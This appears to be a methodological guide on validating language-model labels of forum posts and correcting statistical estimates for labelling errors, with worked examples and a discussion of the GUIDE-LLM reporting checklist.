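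Wang and colleagues had a model code 16 features of each Reddit post and got an overall F1 of 0.73. The F1 was only 0.54 for two features central to the study: how the older person responded to a warning, and what the family did to protect them. Two people therefore relabelled 1,000 new posts for these features, and the F1 against the model's labels rose to 0.89. Such a large rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The coders worked in several rounds and may have changed how they applied the two categories.

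### The alternative annotator test

Researchers still have to decide whether a given score is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test of whether the model is an acceptable substitute for a human coder. It works like this:

1. At least three people code the same posts.
2. The researcher sets aside one person's codes. On each post, the model gets a point if it matches at least as many of the remaining coders as that person does. The person gets a point if they match at least as many as the model does. In a tie, both get a point.
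3. The researcher averages the points over all the posts, which gives the model and the person a score each.
4. Because people cost more, the researcher subtracts an allowance from the person's score. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained coders such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. A paired t-test shows whether the model's score is higher than the reduced human score by more than chance would explain. If it is, the model beats that person.
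6. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a stricter threshold for significance because there are several tests.
7. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose three trained coders label 100 posts. The model ties with the first coder on 80 posts, does better on 8 and does worse on 12. Ties count for both, so the model scores 0.88 and the coder scores 0.92. Subtracting the allowance of 0.15 lowers the coder's score to 0.77, and the model's lead is significant (p = 0.008). With an allowance of 0.1, the coder's score is 0.82 and the model's lead is no longer significant (p = 0.09).

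The allowance lets a model pass despite being slightly worse than the human coders, so the result can depend on its size. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, nearly every model passed when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. Researchers should choose the allowance before they see the results.

The t-test needs at least 30 posts. Calderon and colleagues found that 50 to 100 were usually enough, or 100 to 150 with an allowance of 0.1. They prefer three coders to two because a test with two only shows which coder the model resembles more.

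#### Rare categories and shared bias

The basic test is unreliable for rare categories. If 5% of posts are victim reports, a script that returns 0 for every post ties with a perfect coder on 95% of them. On 100 posts, the script scores 0.95 against the coder's 1.00 and passes even with an allowance of 0.1.

Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and suggest giving posts more weight when their majority label is rare. The victim reports together then count as much as all the other posts together, so the script scores 0.5 and fails. But with only five reports among 100 posts, the weighted sample is about as informative as 19 equally weighted posts, so the researcher needs a sample with many more reports.

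The test is also weak because it uses the other coders as the standard. A model that always matches the majority gets a perfect score, even if the majority is wrong. Suppose all three coders treat a seller's disappearance as fraud, although under the codebook that isn't enough. A model that follows the codebook will then score lower than one that repeats the coders' mistake.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the original test's designers, examines this in simulations where the humans tended to choose the same wrong label and the model didn't. The original test passed 18% of the models that were less accurate than the humans, when it should have passed at most 5%.

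Only 2% of those models passed their new test. The test repeatedly draws three human codes for each post, replaces one with the model's code and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if the replacement increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error. Each post needs three human codes, but different people can code different posts, which suits crowdsourced work.

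About 100 posts are often enough for the new test, though yes-or-no codes need more. With 200 posts, 82% of the better models passed when there were two categories, and at least 98% passed when there were four or more. On 20 real datasets, models passed 47% of the time, even with the best prompt for each model.

Neither test can detect a mistake that the model and the human coders both make. A pass also means little if the human coders hardly agree with each other. When alpha among the simulated human coders was below 0.05, a model that labelled at random passed the new test 62% to 92% of the time. Omar and colleagues recommend using the new test only if human alpha is at least 0.2, which is still far too low for most research.

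### Repeat the run, reword the prompt, change the model

Researchers can test stability without human codes, so they can use a much larger batch of posts. The simplest check is to run the same prompt several times and count the labels that change.

Rewording the prompt is a harder test. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning and used each one to have GPT-4o mini sort 500 questions by the kind of answer required, such as a person or a number. Accuracy ranged from 55% to 81%. It was highest when Liu told the model to examine the question's meaning and lowest when Liu asked it what answer someone would expect. GPT-4o mini is old and small, so a current model's accuracy might vary less. But Liu wrote all 20 prompts alone, and prompts from different researchers might differ more in wording.

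Taking a majority vote over several prompts makes the labels depend less on wording. Two single prompts gave the same label about 71% of the time, while two majority votes, each over ten prompts, agreed about 95% of the time. Consistent labels can still be wrong, though. When the model rated the truth of political claims, the wording made less difference, but the model gave the exact correct rating only about 30% of the time.

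*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) found that choices such as the model and the wording of the prompt could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. The researchers recommend varying prompts, models and the number of runs according to a plan, and warn against trying prompts until one gives the desired finding. A prompt that worked elsewhere also needs testing, because *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) found that performance varied with the prompt, the task and the model.

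The researcher should compare the share of posts in every category across variations. If threats make up 1% of posts with one wording and 3% with another, the study can't report 2% as though the wording made no difference.

### Use disagreement between models to direct human coders

When several models have labelled the posts, people can concentrate on the posts where the labels differ. For example, in *Me and My Bot*, a Reddit study of AI companions, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 Flash separately coded 5,504 posts for three things, and the label that at least two of them chose became the final code.

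| Code | All three agree | Two agree | No majority | Average kappa between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the post about the author's own bot? | 59.8% | 40.1% | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| The author's emotional tone | 55.1% | 39.8% | 5.0% | 0.47 |
| Main topic | 49.3% | 40.9% | 9.8% | 0.60 |

In the blind check described earlier, the study's author agreed with the models about 87% of the time. The 125 posts in that check came from a random batch of 175 that the models had coded before the full run, and included some on which all the models had agreed.

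The sample overrepresented disputed posts, so the 87% probably understates agreement on ordinary posts. Suppose the sample had 45 unanimous posts with 96% agreement and 80 disputed posts with 82%. Overall agreement would be 87%, but at the same rates it would be about 90% in a batch where 60% of posts were unanimous. Researchers who sample this way should report agreement for each group so that readers can do this calculation.

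The author then revised the codebook or corrected errors in response to the disagreements, so the 87% partly describes an earlier version of the procedure. A second blind sample would have shown how well the final version worked.

When the models had no majority, GPT-4o's label was final because it had matched the majority most often on the other posts. But GPT-4o's own vote counted toward those majorities, and a good record on easier posts is weak evidence that it labels the hardest ones correctly. A person could have coded the disputed posts, about 275 for tone and 540 for topic, in about 14 hours at a minute each.

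The human check needed to include unanimous posts because models often make the same mistake. All three models gave the same emotional tone to about 3,030 posts. If 5% of those labels were wrong, reading only the disputed posts would miss about 150 errors. A random sample of 100 unanimous posts would probably reveal a problem of that size. If the sample contained no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 90 posts.

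### Decide category by category, then watch the full run

Before the test, the researcher should write down the precision and recall required for each category, based on how the study will use the labels. On the electronics forum, the model might meet the requirements for sale listings, which it can then label alone. It might have high recall but poor precision for victim reports, in which case it can pick out candidates for people to code. If its labels for veiled threats change with every rewording of the prompt, people should code those posts, or the study should drop the category.

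Wang and colleagues accepted poor precision in exchange for higher recall when they screened for relevant posts. On 5,000 Reddit test posts, Qwen3.7-Flash found 93.7% of the relevant ones, but only 59.1% of the posts it flagged were relevant. Smaller models trained for the task had better F1 scores but missed more relevant posts.

Their figures also suggest an easy way to check the full run by comparing the share of posts the model flags with the share it flagged in the test. The recall and precision imply that Qwen flagged about 22% of the Reddit test posts, but it kept 11% of the full set. On the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba, GPT-5.5 flagged about 15% of the test posts but kept only 0.3% of the full set. Unless some other filter removed posts, either the test posts weren't typical or the model behaved differently in the full run. In both cases, the measured recall may not hold for the full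 set.

Fang and colleagues warn that hosted models may change without notice. To catch such changes, researchers can also mix about 100 test posts into the full run at regular intervals, then stop the run and retest the model if the labels on those posts start to change.

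## How do labelling errors change a study's conclusions?

A model can pass its tests and still give a study the wrong result, because small error rates add up over many posts. Suppose 2% of 100,000 forum posts are victim reports, and the model finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 3% of the other posts.

| | Posts | Flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Victim reports | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Other posts | 98,000 | 2,940 |
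| Total | 100,000 | 4,740 |

The model labels 97% of the posts correctly, but only 38% of the posts it flags (1,800 of 4,740) are victim reports. A researcher who counts the flags will report that 4.7% of posts describe fraud, more than double the true share.

The errors also make changes look smaller than they are. If the true share of fraud reports doubles to 4% the next year, the model will flag 6,480 posts, an apparent rise of only 37%.

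### Correcting a count from known error rates

If the researcher knows the model's error rates, they can work backwards from the flags to the true share. Let *p* be the true share, *r* the recall and *f* the share of other posts that the model wrongly flags. The measured share *m* is then:

> m = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for *p* gives:

> p = (m − f) / (r − f)

In the example, *p* = (0.0474 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.0174 / 0.87, or 2.0%. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the researchers who published it in 1978.

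The correction is only as good as the error rates. Here is what the same 4,740 flags imply if the rates are slightly different:

| Recall | Other posts wrongly flagged | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.0% | 2.00% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 2.56% |
| 90% | 3.5% | 1.43% |
| 80% | 3.0% | 2.26% |

If *f* is really 2.5% rather than 3%, the corrected share rises by more than a quarter. A half-point change in *f* affects the corrected share more than a ten-point change in recall, because *f* applies to 98,000 posts and recall to only 2,000.

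Measuring *f* that precisely takes a large sample. A random sample of 1,000 posts would contain about 980 that are not victim reports, which is enough to estimate a rate of 3% to within about one percentage point. Estimating it to within a quarter of a point would take about 18,000 posts.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when *r* − *f* is small. For example, if a model flags 60% of victim reports and 50% of other posts, the formula divides by 0.1, which multiplies any error in the numerator by ten. But a large *r* − *f* doesn't guarantee a stable estimate for a rare category. On the forum, *r* − *f* is 0.87, but the estimate is still fragile because most of the measured 4.74% is false flags that the researcher has to subtract.

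The error rates measured on the test sample must also hold for the posts being counted. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a model's judgements of whether pairs of items from different peer reviewers were similar. On the test pairs, the model identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 others. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the rate of wrong matches runs from about 1% to 9%. The researchers allowed for this uncertainty by redrawing both error rates at random 10,000 times and recalculating the result each time.

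That procedure doesn't show whether the rates apply elsewhere. The test pairs all came from a set built around AI reviews, but the researchers also used the rates for pairs of human reviews. They call the assumption that the rates hold there plausible but untested. A researcher who measures error rates on one forum and uses them on another makes a similar assumption.

### Correcting a count with a random sample of human codes

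A simpler approach is to measure how far the model's total is off, without estimating recall or *f*. Suppose people code 1,000 of the 100,000 posts, chosen at random. The model flagged 47 of them and people marked 20 as victim reports, with 18 posts marked by both. The model's share in the sample is 2.7 points too high, so the researcher subtracts 2.7 points from its share in the full set:

> estimate = model's share in the full set + average of (human code − model label) in the sample
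>
> = 4.74% + (2.0% − 4.7%) = 2.04%

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method and showed that it gives valid confidence intervals without assumptions about the model. It works even if the model's errors are all in one direction, provided the hand-coded posts are a random sample of the posts in the study and the human codes are right.

#### Why the correction can be worse than ignoring the model

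The corrected estimate has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to sampling) of about 0.55 points. If the researcher used only the 1,000 human codes, the estimate would be 2.0% with a standard error of 0.44 points, so adding the model's labels made the estimate less precise.

To see why, consider which posts in the sample affect each estimate. The human estimate depends on how many victim reports happened to be drawn, which was 20. The corrected estimate depends on the posts where the human and the model differ. There are 31 of these: 29 that only the model marked and 2 that only people marked. The two standard errors are approximately:

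> human codes alone: √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) = 0.44 points
>
> model plus correction: √((0.031 − 0.027²) / 1,000) = 0.55 points

The second formula leaves out the uncertainty in the model's share of the full set, which is tiny with 100,000 posts.

For rare categories, then, the correction beats human codes alone only if there are fewer disagreements than true cases. Posts that the model missed count towards both numbers, so the model must have more correct flags than false ones. This requires a precision above about 50%, and on the forum it is 38%.

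#### Giving the model's labels less weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by adding a weight, *w*:

> estimate = human share in the sample + w × (model's share in the full set − model's share in the sample)

With *w* = 1 this is the correction above, and with *w* = 0 it uses the human codes alone. The best weight depends on how closely the model's labels follow the human codes:

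> w = covariance of human codes and model labels / ((1 + n/N) × variance of model labels)

Here *n* is the number of posts that people coded and *N* is the number with only a model label. The covariance is 0.018 − 0.02 × 0.047 = 0.0171 and the variance is 0.047 × 0.953 = 0.0448, so *w* is about 0.38. The estimate is 2.0% + 0.38 × (4.74% − 4.70%), which is still about 2.0%. Its standard error falls to 0.36 percentage points.

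The weight is almost the same as the model's precision. This makes sense because a flagged post has about a 38% chance of being a victim report, so each flag should count as 0.38 of a report. The plain correction counts each flag as a whole report and then subtracts most of that, using a small sample to estimate how much.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
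| Model labels alone | 4.74% | 0.07 | 4.6% to 4.9% |
| Known-error-rate correction | 2.05% | 0.63 | 0.8% to 3.3% |
| Model plus correction | 2.04% | 0.55 | 1.0% to 3.1% |
| Human codes alone | 2.00% | 0.44 | 1.1% to 2.9% |
| Weighted correction | 2.02% | 0.36 | 1.3% to 2.7% |

All the methods except the first use the same 1,000 human codes. The first method's interval is by far the narrowest and the only one that misses the true 2%. It accounts for chance variation in which posts were written, but not for the model's mistakes.

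The order of the others matches theoretical results. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the plain correction is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. They also prove that for yes-or-no labels, no method can be more precise than the weighted correction in large samples without extra information or assumptions.

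The gain over human codes alone is modest. Without the model, a researcher would need about 1,490 human codes to get a standard error of 0.36, so the model's 100,000 labels save about 490 human codes, or eight hours of work. A more precise model would save more. When Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic estimated the share of spiral galaxies from more than a million images, the image classifier was so accurate that the weight made little difference, and both versions were much more precise than human labels alone.

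With only 20 victim reports in the sample, all these intervals are approximate.

### Correcting comparisons between groups

Most studies do more than estimate a single share. For example, they test whether new members report fraud more often than old ones. If the model makes errors at the same rates in both groups, the errors usually make the difference look smaller. On the forum, a true difference of 2 points would appear as 2 × (0.90 − 0.03) = 1.74 points.

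If the model's error rates differ between two groups, it can produce a difference where none exists. Suppose 2% of posts in both groups are victim reports and the model catches 90% of them, but it wrongly flags 3% of new members' other posts and 2.5% of old members'. It will then flag 4.74% of new members' posts and 4.25% of old members'. With 100,000 posts in each group, the chance of a gap that large from sampling alone is less than one in a million. Collecting more posts would only make the false finding look more certain.

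Design-based supervised learning (DSL) extends the correction to comparisons like this. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, describe the procedure:

1. People code a random sample of posts. The researcher must know each post's chance of selection, and none may have a chance of zero.
2. A statistical model learns from those posts to predict the human code, using the language model's label and other facts about the post, such as the age of the author's account. It never predicts the code of a post that it learned from.
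3. Every post gets an adjusted label. For a post that nobody coded, this is just the prediction. For a coded post, it is the prediction plus (human code − prediction) / chance of selection.
4. The researcher uses the adjusted labels in the regression, in place of the original ones.

Suppose each post had a 1% chance of selection for human coding and the prediction for flagged posts is 0.38. A flagged post that nobody coded gets 0.38. One coded as a victim report gets 0.38 + 0.62/0.01 = 62.4, and one coded as something else gets 0.38 − 0.38/0.01 = −37.6. Each coded post stands for 100 posts, so its prediction error counts 100 times. This makes the values absurd as labels for single posts, but the averages come out right even if the predictions are poor.

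Each post's chance of being selected for human coding must be known, but it can differ between posts, so people can code a larger share of the flagged ones. If coders picked out posts that seemed interesting, those chances are unknown and researchers have no correct number to divide by.

In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also estimated how common categories were in 17 sets of texts, using labels from an older model, flan-ul2, and 100 human codes. The last three columns give the typical error in percentage points for three of those sets, each with about 500 texts:

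| Task | Model accuracy | Model labels alone | Human codes alone | DSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

With a poor model, DSL does hardly better than human codes alone, but it does little harm. The emotion task is an exception to the usual advice, because the model's own totals were closest to the truth. Its bias was smaller than the sampling error in 100 human codes. The uncorrected confidence intervals were still misleading, since they contained the true share only 67% of the time.

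The model labelled emotion less accurately than misinformation, but its totals for emotion were closer to the truth, probably because more of its errors cancelled out.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that DSL and prediction-powered inference usually beat expert codes alone. But on one set of misinformation articles, DSL did worse than the expert codes at every sample size. The researchers couldn't find the cause. One possibility is that dividing by small selection chances can give a few coded posts a huge influence, which makes the results unstable.

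### When the human codes contain errors

All these corrections treat the human code as the truth, so they move the estimate towards the coders' figure even when it is wrong. Human errors can distort the estimate for a rare category as much as the model's errors can. If 2% of posts are victim reports and the coders wrongly mark 1% of ordinary posts as victim reports too, the human-coded share will be about 3%, and a correction will move the estimate to that figure.

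*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a second correction step. Two people code a random sample of posts, and an expert then rules on most of the posts they disagree on and a smaller random share of those they agree on. The expert's rulings correct the coders' labels, and the corrected labels then correct the model's.

The simplest alternative is to use only the posts the expert ruled on and ignore the rest of the human coding. Compared with this, the two-layer method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% in simulations and in tests on Wikipedia discussion comments, and its confidence intervals were still reliable. The gain depends on the ordinary coders' labels helping to predict how the expert would rule.

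The expert's ruling is only the standard the researchers chose. Chew and Williams define the true label as the one their review procedure would assign, and that label may not reflect what the study set out to measure.

### How often do model labels lead to the wrong conclusion?

The largest test is *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025). "Hacking" means reaching a false conclusion because of how the model was set up, whether by accident or on purpose. The researchers repeated 37 coding tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts each, producing 13 million labels. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, each about a difference between two groups of texts. For example, they tested whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones.

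One study tested each hypothesis twice, once with human labels and once with a model's, and compared the results. Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases, compared with about 50% for the smallest models and 53% for labels chosen at random.

The 31% is an average of two figures. These are the results for GPT-4o, which had the lowest overall rate:

| Result with human labels | Wrong result with GPT-4o's labels | Share of cases |
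|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | Finds a difference | 26% |
| Significant difference | Finds no difference | 32% |
| Significant difference | Finds one in the opposite direction | 4% |

GPT-4o was wrong in 26% of cases where there was no real difference and 36% of cases where there was one. The researchers gave the two kinds of case equal weight. Even when GPT-4o correctly identified a difference and its direction, its estimate of the size was off by 41% on average.

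The risk of a wrong conclusion varied greatly by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some tasks about ideology, factual accuracy and how an issue is framed. It was highest when the result was close to the significance threshold. Better labels reduced the risk, but in one task even a setup with an F1 of 0.96 led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. On several tasks, the models' errors also did more harm than the same number of random errors would have, as we would expect if models make different errors in different groups.

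The newest models in the test, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, date from the spring of 2025, and every model tested is now well behind the best current models. More accurate models carried less risk, so a current model would probably do better than 31%, but these results don't show how much better.

#### Why prompt wording seems to matter so little

Baumann and colleagues also looked at what predicted a wrong conclusion. Whether the labels showed a significant difference accounted for 57% of the variation they could explain, the task for 21% and the F1 score for 8%. The style of the prompt (how detailed it was and whether it included examples) accounted for less than 1%.

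The prompt may still matter, because the analysis already took the F1 score into account. If a better prompt improved the labels, the analysis counted that improvement as an effect of F1, as the researchers acknowledge. All the predictors together also explained only 15% of the variation in whether a conclusion was wrong.

The same study shows that no style of prompt is much safer on average, but that changing the model or prompt can change the result for an individual hypothesis. For 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. For 68% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. Even using only the seven best models, a dishonest researcher could have produced a false difference for 70% of the hypotheses where there was none.

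#### Human labels and corrections

Just 100 human labels gave good protection against false findings. Analyses that used only those labels found a false difference about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 38% for analyses that mixed human and model labels without a correction.

DSL also reduced false findings substantially. In a related method, confidence-driven inference, people code more of the texts that the model seems likely to get wrong. With 100 human labels, this method reduced false findings to the intended 5%. But the corrections missed real differences much more often than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points.

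On the forum, the estimate with the weighted correction has a standard error about five times as large as that of the uncorrected estimate. With such a wide confidence interval, a study can easily fail to detect a small difference between two groups. A hundred hand-coded posts would contain only about two victim reports. The correction loses no information, because the narrower interval was never justified.

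With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20%, lower on average than with any of the corrections. The theory that a well-chosen weight never makes an estimate worse applies to large samples. In a small sample, the researcher has to estimate the weight or the predictions from the same few human codes. The accuracy of an estimate and the rate of wrong conclusions are also different measures, since a correction can bring an estimate closer to the truth on average and still leave it on the wrong side of a significance threshold. A researcher with a few hundred human codes should calculate the result with and without the model's labels, and be suspicious if it is significant only with them.

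#### What counts as the truth?

Baumann and colleagues count a conclusion as wrong if it differs from the one reached using the reference labels. People assigned these labels in all but a few tasks, where the labels record an outside fact. The researchers removed texts whose coders disagreed and treated the remaining labels as free of error. In many tasks, however, only one person had coded each text, so there were no disagreements to find.

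In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura and colleagues found that capable models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, and concluded that a mismatch may come from an ambiguous text or rule. The paper doesn't discuss Baumann and colleagues' study, but if its argument holds there, a second team of careful people might also have reached some of the study's "wrong" conclusions. Baumann and colleagues compared the models with random labels and random errors, but not with a second human team, so we don't know how much of the 31% is specific to models.

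Removing disputed texts answers part of the objection, because models can't be marked wrong on texts that divided the coders. But it makes the test less like a real study, which has to handle such texts somehow. It may also explain why, surprisingly, models did no better on tasks where people agreed more. After the removals, human agreement was perfect on many tasks, so agreement varied little between tasks.

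The objection is weaker against the finding that different setups give opposite answers. If one model's labels show a significant rise and another's show a significant fall in the same texts, they can't both be right, regardless of the human labels. Baumann and colleagues make this point, and also report that their estimates of the risk changed little when they allowed for uncertainty in the results from the human labels.

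### Reporting a range when posts are ambiguous

DSL and prediction-powered inference both assume that every post has one correct label. For posts that the codebook doesn't settle, Nakamura and colleagues propose "ambiguity-aware bounds". The researcher calculates the result twice, once with every ambiguous post counted as 0 and once with every one counted as 1:

> lowest share = (1/N) × sum of (1 − A) × Y
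>
> highest share = (1/N) × sum of [(1 − A) × Y + A]

*N* is the number of posts, *Y* is a post's label, and *A* is 1 if the post is ambiguous and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose people reread the 1,000 forum posts and decide that 15 are clearly victim reports, 975 clearly are not, and 10 could reasonably be coded either way. The share of victim reports in the sample is then between 1.5% and 2.5%. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to about 0.7%–3.5%. Coding more posts would reduce the sampling error, but the gap between 1.5% and 2.5% would remain until somebody wrote a clearer coding rule.

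Nobody can judge the ambiguity of 100,000 posts by hand, so the researchers use disagreement between models as a first guess and correct it with a random sample:

> adjusted A = guess + (S / chance of selection) × (A − guess)

*S* is 1 for posts that people reviewed and 0 for the others. The same correction as before can be applied to ambiguity instead of to the label. If models disagree on 4% of all posts and on 4% of a random sample, and people find that 1% of the sample is ambiguous, the adjusted share of ambiguous posts is 4% + (1% − 4%) = 1%.

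The simple version assumes that the labels of unambiguous posts are correct, but Nakamura and colleagues also give a version that corrects errors in those labels. The range also depends on who decides which posts are ambiguous. Counting too few posts as ambiguous makes the range too narrow, so the researchers advise counting a post as ambiguous whenever another reading is defensible.

They tried the method on a study of which countries describe climate change as a security issue at the United Nations. People reviewed 200 of the 4,525 passages and judged 24 to be ambiguous. In one of these, the speaker called climate change "a grave threat to humankind's survival" but didn't suggest any role for the Security Council, which the definition required. Ordinary regression and DSL both gave fairly precise results. But with the bounds, an estimated difference between groups of countries could reverse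 direction depending on how the ambiguous passages were coded.

That test is cautious, perhaps too cautious. To find the lowest possible result for a group of countries, the method codes each ambiguous passage in whichever way lowers the result most. This can mean counting one country's borderline speech as being about security but not another country's similar speech, which no coder with a consistent rule would do. A researcher can also run the regression with all the ambiguous passages coded 0 and then with all of them coded 1. If the result holds in both regressions but not across the full bounds, only inconsistent coding of the ambiguous passages, or a rule that happens to separate the groups, would overturn it.

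## What must a study report?

To judge a corrected estimate, readers need to know how the researchers chose the posts, what the human coders decided and where the model went wrong. Many papers report far less. A good starting point is GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for studies that use language models in behavioural and social science. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published it in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2026 as *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*.

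### The GUIDE-LLM checklist

The researchers used a Delphi study, in which experts vote on proposals over several rounds. A core team of ten drafted 29 items. In the autumn of 2025, 68 experts rated each item, and the team then merged or dropped some, leaving 22. A panel of 80 experts voted on whether to include each one, and the 14 that got more than two-thirds of the votes became the checklist.

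| What to report | Votes to include | Problem this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| What the model was for | 97.5% | A "check" that was really the only coding |
| How much people oversaw it | 73.8% | Labels that nobody reviewed |
| Exact model, version and date of access | 100% | A model that has since changed or gone |
| Type of access, and separate requests or one conversation | 85% | Earlier posts affecting later labels |
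| Settings and number of runs | 93.8% | Labels that change from run to run |
| Customisation, such as extra training or web search | 83.8% | A setup that nobody else can recreate |
| Memory between sessions | 78.8% | Old chats affecting new labels |
| Exact prompts | 98.8% | Missing or loaded definitions |
| System-wide instructions | 87.5% | Instructions outside the main prompt |
| Handling of personal or sensitive data | 75% | Private posts sent to a company without safeguards |
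| Human validation | 85% | Labels that nobody compared with human codes |
| Processing of the model's answers | 77.5% | Refusals recorded as "no" |
| Code for running the model | 85% | Faults in the script, such as cut-off posts |
| Funding and other ties to AI companies | 72.5% | A financial interest in a good result |

The vote shows what a group of specialists considers the minimum a study should report, not whether studies become more accurate when researchers fill in the form. Every expert was offered co-authorship, so the panel overlapped with the authors, and 68 of the 80 worked in North America or Europe. The panel suggested few new items and the core team adopted none of them, so the checklist covers only what was in the team's first draft.

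#### What a useful answer contains

Researchers should give the full name of the model snapshot, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", because "GPT-4o" refers to several snapshots. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, warn that OpenAI silently updates models whose names end in "latest". Researchers who run a model on their own computer should also report its size and any quantization (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory).

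A study should report its full prompt, including every definition and example. GUIDE-LLM also has researchers explain how they revised the prompt and whether they did so after seeing results. Without this, readers can't tell whether the accuracy figures come from a fair test or from the best of, say, 20 attempts, which may have scored well by chance.

Settings include the temperature, the maximum answer length and, for newer models, how much the model reasons before answering. Feuerriegel and colleagues note that some models, including GPT-5, don't let users set a temperature. They also warn that hardware differences can make labels vary at a temperature of zero, so the number of runs is worth reporting even when every setting is fixed.

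For human validation, researchers should report how many people checked the labels, what training they had, how the posts were selected and whether the checkers could see the model's answers. They should also report how they settled disagreements and whether they used the results to change the prompt. But GUIDE-LLM doesn't set a minimum score or require a particular method, so a researcher who briefly looked at 50 labels and approved them all could complete this item honestly.

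The item on processing the model's answers covers refusals and other non-answers. Researchers should report how many answers they couldn't use, what they did with them and how many posts they left out.

#### Useful items that are only optional

Eight items missed the two-thirds threshold and became optional. The item on conversation transcripts got 53 of the 54 votes it needed. Several experts told the core team they had voted against items they valued because those items didn't apply to every kind of study. For a study that counts posts, two of the optional items should be treated as required.

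Fifty-six percent of the panel voted to include whether the model may have seen the test posts and their labels in training, known as training-data leakage. Törnberg's *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes two cases. If the model saw all the posts in training but not their labels, its test score may still be a fair guide to how well it codes the rest of the posts. If it saw only the older posts, it may code those better than the new ones, and the difference could look like a change on the forum. Törnberg therefore advises validating the older and newer posts separately.

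The other is comparison with other models or methods, which got 49%. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera show why this comparison matters and why it isn't enough. They used labels for tweets by members of the US Congress to estimate whether Republicans were more uncivil than Democrats. The estimate was negative with human labels but positive with labels from all ten setups of generative models, and eight of the positive estimates were statistically significant. A researcher who compared only those ten setups would have been reassured by their agreement, even though they were all wrong. Labels from RoBERTa, an older kind of language model that the researchers had trained on human labels, gave an estimate close to the human one, and so did labels from all ten setups after a correction based on human codes.

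### Where other guidance goes further

None of the 14 items in GUIDE-LLM covers how labelling errors affect a study's results, and this is its largest gap. Camuffo and colleagues fill it in their own checklist by asking researchers to report each estimate before and after correction, with standard errors, and to name the correction method. They also ask researchers to report how often human reviewers overturned the model's labels.

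Fang and colleagues want researchers to set a target for agreement before coding starts. They also want researchers to log every request and answer, because a final prompt in an appendix doesn't show what happened to any particular post. They recommend storing the code and logs in a dated public archive, after removing private information.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera want researchers to publish the human codebook as well as the prompt. Researchers seldom copy the codebook into the prompt word for word, and a reader who has both can see what changed. They also ask for a summary of the prompts researchers tried and rejected, since listing every attempt would be unrealistic.

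Törnberg expects researchers to justify their choice of model, which is optional in GUIDE-LLM. He also wants them to describe the model's failures and explain why these don't undermine the findings. But his practical minimum of 20 to 30 validation posts per category is too low for most counts. If a model finds 20 of 25 victim reports, its recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 61% to 91%.

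#### Do journals require a checklist?

Many journals require a reporting guideline, according to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026), which describes one for medical studies called TRIPOD-LLM. It isn't clear that any journal requires GUIDE-LLM. Its creators write in their instructions that completing every item is "not a prescriptive requirement", and they suggest attaching the form to the paper as supplementary material.

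Some researchers already do this. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes the form, and *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) goes through the items one by one. The second paper gives model names and access dates, and notes that some of the names could later point to different models.

Journals' other rules vary widely. *Political Analysis* won't formally accept a paper until it has verified that the data and code are public, according to *Making data available for replication*. The *American Journal of Political Science*'s *AI Policy* makes authors responsible for the accuracy of anything AI produced or informed. The strictest rule, for a special issue of *Psychological Science* on language models, excludes studies that use closed commercial models as part of their technical workflow.

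### When a company withdraws the model

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera call a result replicable if the same data, code and model produce it again, and robust if other reasonable models lead to similar findings. Once a company withdraws a model snapshot, nobody outside the company can test whether results that used it are replicable. Other researchers can still code the posts with a new model, but if the result changes, they can't rerun the old model to find out why.

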